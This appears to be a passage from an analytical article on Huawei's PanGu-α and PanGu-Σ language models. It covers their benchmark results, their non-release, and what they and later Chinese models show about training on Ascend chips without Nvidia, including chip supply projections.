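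The lead over ERNIE comes almost entirely from four fill-in-the-blank tests: PD, CFT, CMRC2017 and CMRC2019. PanGu-Σ averaged 85.5 on these and ERNIE 70.7. On the other twelve tests, PanGu-Σ roughly matched ERNIE, averaging 57.6 to ERNIE's 57.3, with about a seventh of ERNIE's parameters. ERNIE was ahead on both news and app classification. In three of the four fill-in-the-blank tests, the model only had to choose among words that appear in the passage. Such tests are also easier for a model that saw the original text in training, and Ren and colleagues report no check for that.

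The English comparison is weaker. It uses SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tests, and the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Both models worked zero-shot.

| Test | GPT-3 13B | PanGu-Σ |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| CB: does a text support a claim? | 19.6 | 55.4 |
| COPA: choosing a cause or effect | 84.0 | 79.0 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 62.8 | 59.2 |
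| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| MultiRC: questions about a passage | 71.4 | 59.3 |
| ReCoRD: filling in a missing name | 89.0 | 84.4 |
| Average | 57.2 | 64.6 |

PanGu-Σ has a higher average than GPT-3 but scores lower on six of the eight tests. WiC accounts for 6.3 of the 7.4 points between the averages. Guessing on WiC would score about 50, so PanGu-Σ's 50.8 is no better than chance, and GPT-3's zero probably reflects a problem with the test's format. Without WiC and CB, GPT-3 averages 73.0 and PanGu-Σ averages 68.5. Ren and colleagues say that PanGu-Σ "roughly meets" GPT-3's performance, which is fair if a little generous, and note that it had been trained on only 112 billion English tokens.

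### Translation, code and conversation

For other tasks, the team fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of each task. They measured translation with BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the output matches a human translation. On the WMT20 Chinese-to-English test, PanGu-Σ scored 36.6, ahead of ERNIE 3.0's 26.8 but behind the 37.1 of CeMAT, a model built for translation. On the older WMT17 test, it beat CeMAT by 3.0 points into Chinese and 0.7 into English. Perhaps the most useful result is that it still scored 31.0 on WMT20 after fine-tuning on 300,000 sentence pairs instead of 26 million.

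The code test, MBPP, has 500 short Python problems. PanGu-Σ solved 26.8 per cent at the first attempt. PanGu-Coder, an earlier Huawei model with only 2.6 billion parameters, solved 25.4 per cent, or seven fewer problems. However, PanGu-Σ had trained on less code, with 75 billion tokens compared with PanGu-Coder's 387 billion tokens of Python.

PanGu-Σ's gains in conversation were also small given how much larger it is. Three people rated chats that each system held with itself, judging whether the replies were sensible, specific and interesting. PanGu-Σ averaged 0.758 out of 1, and PanGu-Bot, a 2.6-billion-parameter system based on PanGu-α, averaged 0.721. On factual questions, human raters gave PanGu-Σ 0.774 and PanGu-Bot 0.738.

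### GPT-4 and the question of release

The PanGu-Σ paper appeared on 20 March 2023, within a week of OpenAI's release of GPT-4. Ren and colleagues cite GPT-4 as an example of a model that handles images as well as text, but they do not compare PanGu-Σ's results with those of GPT-4 or ChatGPT. They had not trained the base model to follow instructions, and they describe the methods behind ChatGPT as promising but requiring a lot of labelled data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 800 times the figure calculated above for PanGu-Σ.

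Outside researchers have not been able to check the scores, because Huawei does not appear to have released the model. Epoch AI's table lists both the weights (the trained parameters) and the training code as unreleased. The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series* lists a 7-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model among the commercial Pangu models that Huawei did open. In August 2026, Open Source For You's *Huawei open sources 505B openPangu AI, drops weights and code* reported that the 505-billion-parameter openPangu model would, if its training history was confirmed, be the first open-weight model above 500 billion parameters trained without Nvidia chips. PanGu-Σ is about twice that size, and would have been the first such model three years earlier if Huawei had published its weights.

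## What the models show about training without Nvidia

PanGu-α's developers presented it as an achievement of domestic technology from the start. Ding and Xiao see the "domestic full-stack" label as part of a wider pattern of Chinese developers promoting their models by pointing to the domestic technology behind them. Baidu's researchers did the same with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which Huawei later compared with PanGu-Σ. They emphasised that they had used Ascend 910s, but they had also trained Titan on Nvidia V100s.

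Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, commented on both PanGu models in his English-language newsletter, *Import AI*. In issue 247, Clark (2021) classed PanGu-α's use of Huawei processors as "chiplomacy", his word for the politics of chips, and called the processors notable without drawing a conclusion. He also wrote that the model did "extraordinarily well" on Chinese benchmarks, although the published scores are for its two smaller versions.

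Two years later, Clark (2023), in *Import AI 322*, saw PanGu-Σ as a test of "homegrown software and homegrown semiconductors" but found it "less impressive than it sounds". One of his reasons was that 329 billion training tokens seemed too few for a trillion parameters, based on DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which implies about 20 tokens per parameter for a dense model. PanGu-Σ had 25 training tokens for each parameter used to process a given token, but only 0.3 for each parameter in the whole model, so his doubt applies more to the experts than to the shared layers.

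By 2025 Clark's wording had become more careful. In *Import AI 409*, he called Pangu Ultra, a later Huawei model, an "important proof-point" for training on a "Chinese-designed chip", and mentioned rumours that TSMC had manufactured the chips (Clark, 2025).

### Independent system or rare exception

PanGu-α appeared eighteen months before the US export controls of October 2022 cut China off from Nvidia's A100, when most Chinese laboratories could still buy that chip. It therefore fits poorly with some accounts of an independent Chinese system taking shape. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), for example, starts from the October 2022 controls and argues that US export controls became a "catalyst" for Chinese chips and for software to go with them.

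Counts of models by training chip suggest that the PanGu models are exceptions. Ding and Xiao say that only three of their 26 models from 2020 to 2022 explicitly report training without Nvidia chips. One of the three, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, does not qualify, but their table also lists Zidong Taichu, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained on Ascend chips, so the total is still three. The other two are PanGu-α and BaGuaLu, which was trained on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. The table lists Nvidia chips for 16 models and does not identify the chip maker for the remaining seven.

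In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) looked at a larger set of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and similarly found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. They date the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware to January 2024, when iFlytek released Spark 3.5. This date overlooks both PanGu models, even though Epoch AI, which published the article, lists PanGu-Σ in its own table with 512 Ascend 910s. A stricter definition of Chinese hardware, such as chips manufactured in China, might exclude the two models, but the article gives no such definition.

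All such counts are incomplete because many developers do not disclose their hardware. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, at least 40 per cent of top models come with no indication of the hardware used. Still, the PanGu models were clearly unusual for their time. Huawei, which sells the chips, helped to build both, so they provide little evidence of whether a laboratory without Huawei's engineers could have done the same.

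### Four separate claims

The statement that China can train large models without Nvidia combines four claims:

1. A large training run can finish on Ascend chips.
2. Such a run can use the chips efficiently.
3. The resulting model can compete with the best of its time.
4. China can make the chips in the necessary quantity.

Both models are evidence that a training run can finish on Ascend chips. PanGu-Σ is the better evidence, because its team trained it on 512 chips for about 100 days. The PanGu-α team used four times as many chips, which is a harder test of the links between them, but the model's token count is uncertain, so it is difficult to say how long the completed run was.

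Neither model supports the claim of efficiency. The PanGu-α paper gives no utilisation figure, and PanGu-Σ's throughput implies utilisation of about 4 per cent. It would be unfair to blame the chip alone, because the team fitted the model onto about half the chips it would normally have needed, and constantly moving data to and from the servers' memory would have slowed Nvidia chips too.

There is little evidence on quality. PanGu-α's smallest version generally did better than CPM, whose developers used Nvidia V100s, so the Ascend system did not obviously reduce quality. The largest version has no published task scores. PanGu-Σ did somewhat better than ERNIE 3.0 Titan in Chinese, but Titan was fifteen months old by then and had also run partly on Ascend chips. GPT-4 was already out, and PanGu-Σ was not competitive with the best models of its time.

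Training the two models took at most 2,560 Ascend chips in total, and those chips came from Taiwan, so neither model is evidence that China can make them in quantity.

### Where the chips came from

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 three months later, and TSMC could still manufacture it. In May 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. PanGu-α appeared seven months later, so its 2,048 chips must have been made before the cut-off, as PanGu-Σ's 512 very likely were.

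The memory was almost certainly foreign as well. Chinese manufacturers are only now starting to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to a 2026 Epoch AI analysis of Huawei's chip supply. The PanGu models therefore show that Huawei could design a usable AI processor and write the software for it, but they are not evidence of domestic manufacturing.

Huawei turned to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, for the later 910B. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of its chips of this class work, against about 90 per cent at TSMC. Huawei also continued to obtain silicon from TSMC indirectly. TSMC made dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for a Chinese firm called Sophgo, and reverse engineering showed that they matched those in the 910B. Blablová and Rahman also cite an estimate that TSMC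 shipped more than two million such dies to companies acting for Huawei.

The 910C combines two large dies in one package. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Even a model trained on 910Cs in 2026 may therefore have depended on foreign factories, although SMIC is expected to make most of the dies for the newer Ascend 950.

### Huawei's later models

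Huawei has since provided much stronger evidence that large training runs on Ascend chips can finish. Pangu Ultra, from April 2025, is a dense model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 8,192 of them. Clark says it was trained on 12.3 trillion tokens, though the three stages he lists add up to 13.2 trillion. Either figure implies roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400 times the computation used to train PanGu-Σ. Clark judged the model good but not world-leading.

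*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu Team, deals more directly with efficiency. It describes a sparse model that uses 39 billion of its 718 billion parameters for each token. The team simulated around 10,000 designs to find one that suited Ascend chips, then trained the model on about 6,000 of them. Chip utilisation rose from 18.9 per cent to 30.0 per cent. The biggest improvement came from reducing delays in the host processors, which issue work to the AI chips. The team also arranged for chips to exchange data while computing, so they spent less time waiting.

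Pangu Ultra MoE's 30 per cent is not directly comparable with PanGu-Σ's 4 per cent. At the reported 1.46 million tokens a second, the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token gives about 15 per cent of peak speed, assuming the chips were 910Bs. The rule omits the arithmetic of attention, which probably explains most of the difference between 15 and 30 per cent. Even by this measure, Pangu Ultra MoE's training reached more than three times PanGu-Σ's share of peak speed.

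Pangu Ultra MoE's test results are also much better evidence that an Ascend-trained model can compete. It scored 81.3 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 79.8 for DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model released in January 2025. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 64.3 against R1's 65.9. However, the training software was less independent of Nvidia than in 2021, because the team used Huawei's MindSpeed library and Nvidia's Megatron instead of MindSpore.

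The origin of another Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, has been disputed. On 4 July 2025, a group of researchers alleged on GitHub that the parameters in its attention layers had an extremely similar distribution to those in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that it had developed and trained the model on Ascend hardware and had not built it by further training another company's model.

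The dispute matters here because Alibaba relies mainly on Nvidia chips. If Pangu Pro MoE had started from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen, it would show only that Ascend chips can continue a training run after others had done the most computationally demanding part. The similar statistics are grounds for suspicion, but they do not prove where the parameters came from. PanGu-Σ also started from existing parameters, but they came from PanGu-α, which was itself trained on Ascend chips.

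Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro, with 505 billion parameters, followed in July 2026. Huawei trained it on about 34 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as PanGu-Σ. Outsiders can test its quality because Huawei published the weights, but they cannot confirm from the weights alone which chips Huawei used.

### Training outside Huawei

Other developers have had more mixed results with Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but according to Epoch AI, it could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Because DeepSeek's engineers are among the most capable in China, this is probably the strongest evidence against treating Huawei's own results as typical.

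DeepSeek's next major model, V4, has not been shown to reverse that failure. Huawei announced in April 2026 that its chips would support V4, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. But "training" covers several stages, as Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes most of the computation in a training run. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. Cunningham estimates that the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips allocated to DeepSeek could serve its current users and handle much of its post-training, but finds nothing that establishes V4 was pre-trained on them.

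*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports post-training all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. With the openly available training recipe, utilisation was only 11.67 per cent. Early profiling showed that the chips spent about half their working time on communication. V4's sparse attention was also a problem. It saves arithmetic by comparing each token with only selected parts of the text, but finding and moving those parts left the chips' arithmetic units largely idle.

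The team changed how the model was split across chips and rewrote the slowest routines, partly with a purpose-built AI agent, and reached 34.22 per cent. The difference roughly indicates how much a laboratory loses if it cannot do this work itself. The institute also used the method to specialise V4-Pro in operations research (the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport), which raised its average test score in that field from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent.

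The largest pre-training run reported on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food delivery and local services company. Meituan said it trained LongCat-2.0, a sparse model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators and over 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham estimates the computation at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about the same as for Pangu Ultra. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests the 910B or something similar.

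Meituan reports that the run finished without returning to an earlier saved state, which is impressive for a cluster of that size. Meituan did not publish the cluster's utilisation. Cunningham's estimate that the run took 33 days assumes 30 per cent utilisation, a figure taken from Huawei's results, so the estimate is not separate evidence of efficiency. On independent tests LongCat-2.0 performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

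Xing4.1-Preview, a model from the state-owned operator China Telecom, is a more direct successor to the PanGu approach. It has 285 billion parameters, and China Telecom trained it with Huawei's MindSpore framework on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The cluster's peak speed is almost twelve times that of the one used for PanGu-α. MindSpore thus remains in use for large models outside Huawei, even though the Pangu Ultra MoE team chose other software.

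Large training runs on Ascend chips still take far more hardware than they would with Nvidia's latest chips. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 delivers as much training performance as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs (the 950DT is the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory). Pre-training a model the size of Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 would take roughly 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about five.

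### How many chips Huawei can make

The claim about quantity remains the weakest. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips that are much faster. Measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

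Sales figures for China alone can give a more favourable impression. Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2025, or 1.65 million units, according to the market research firm IDC, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. This share counts units, regardless of how fast each chip is or where its parts come from.

The immediate bottleneck is memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before US controls on it took effect around the end of 2024, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. It estimates that only 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total will be the 950PR, which uses slower memory that is easier to obtain. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around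 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Large training runs are still possible despite this shortage. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could be enough to develop a model on the scale of Kimi K3, including the experiments before the final run. That is a small part of Huawei's annual production, but many companies want the same chips, and most also need them to run finished models for their users.

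Huawei set out its plans in a 2026 keynote at ISCAS, an engineering conference. According to Epoch AI, the next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, should each double performance. SMIC's manufacturing process will improve only slightly, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Huawei also plans to compensate for slower chips by connecting more of them, with systems of 8,192 chips due at the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later. From 2030, it intends to stack layers of computing circuits in its Ascend chips, a technique it calls LogicFolding.

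Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but expects the company's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. Nvidia plans to stack computing circuits too, in 2028 and with a denser manufacturing process. Even in an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 per cent of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.
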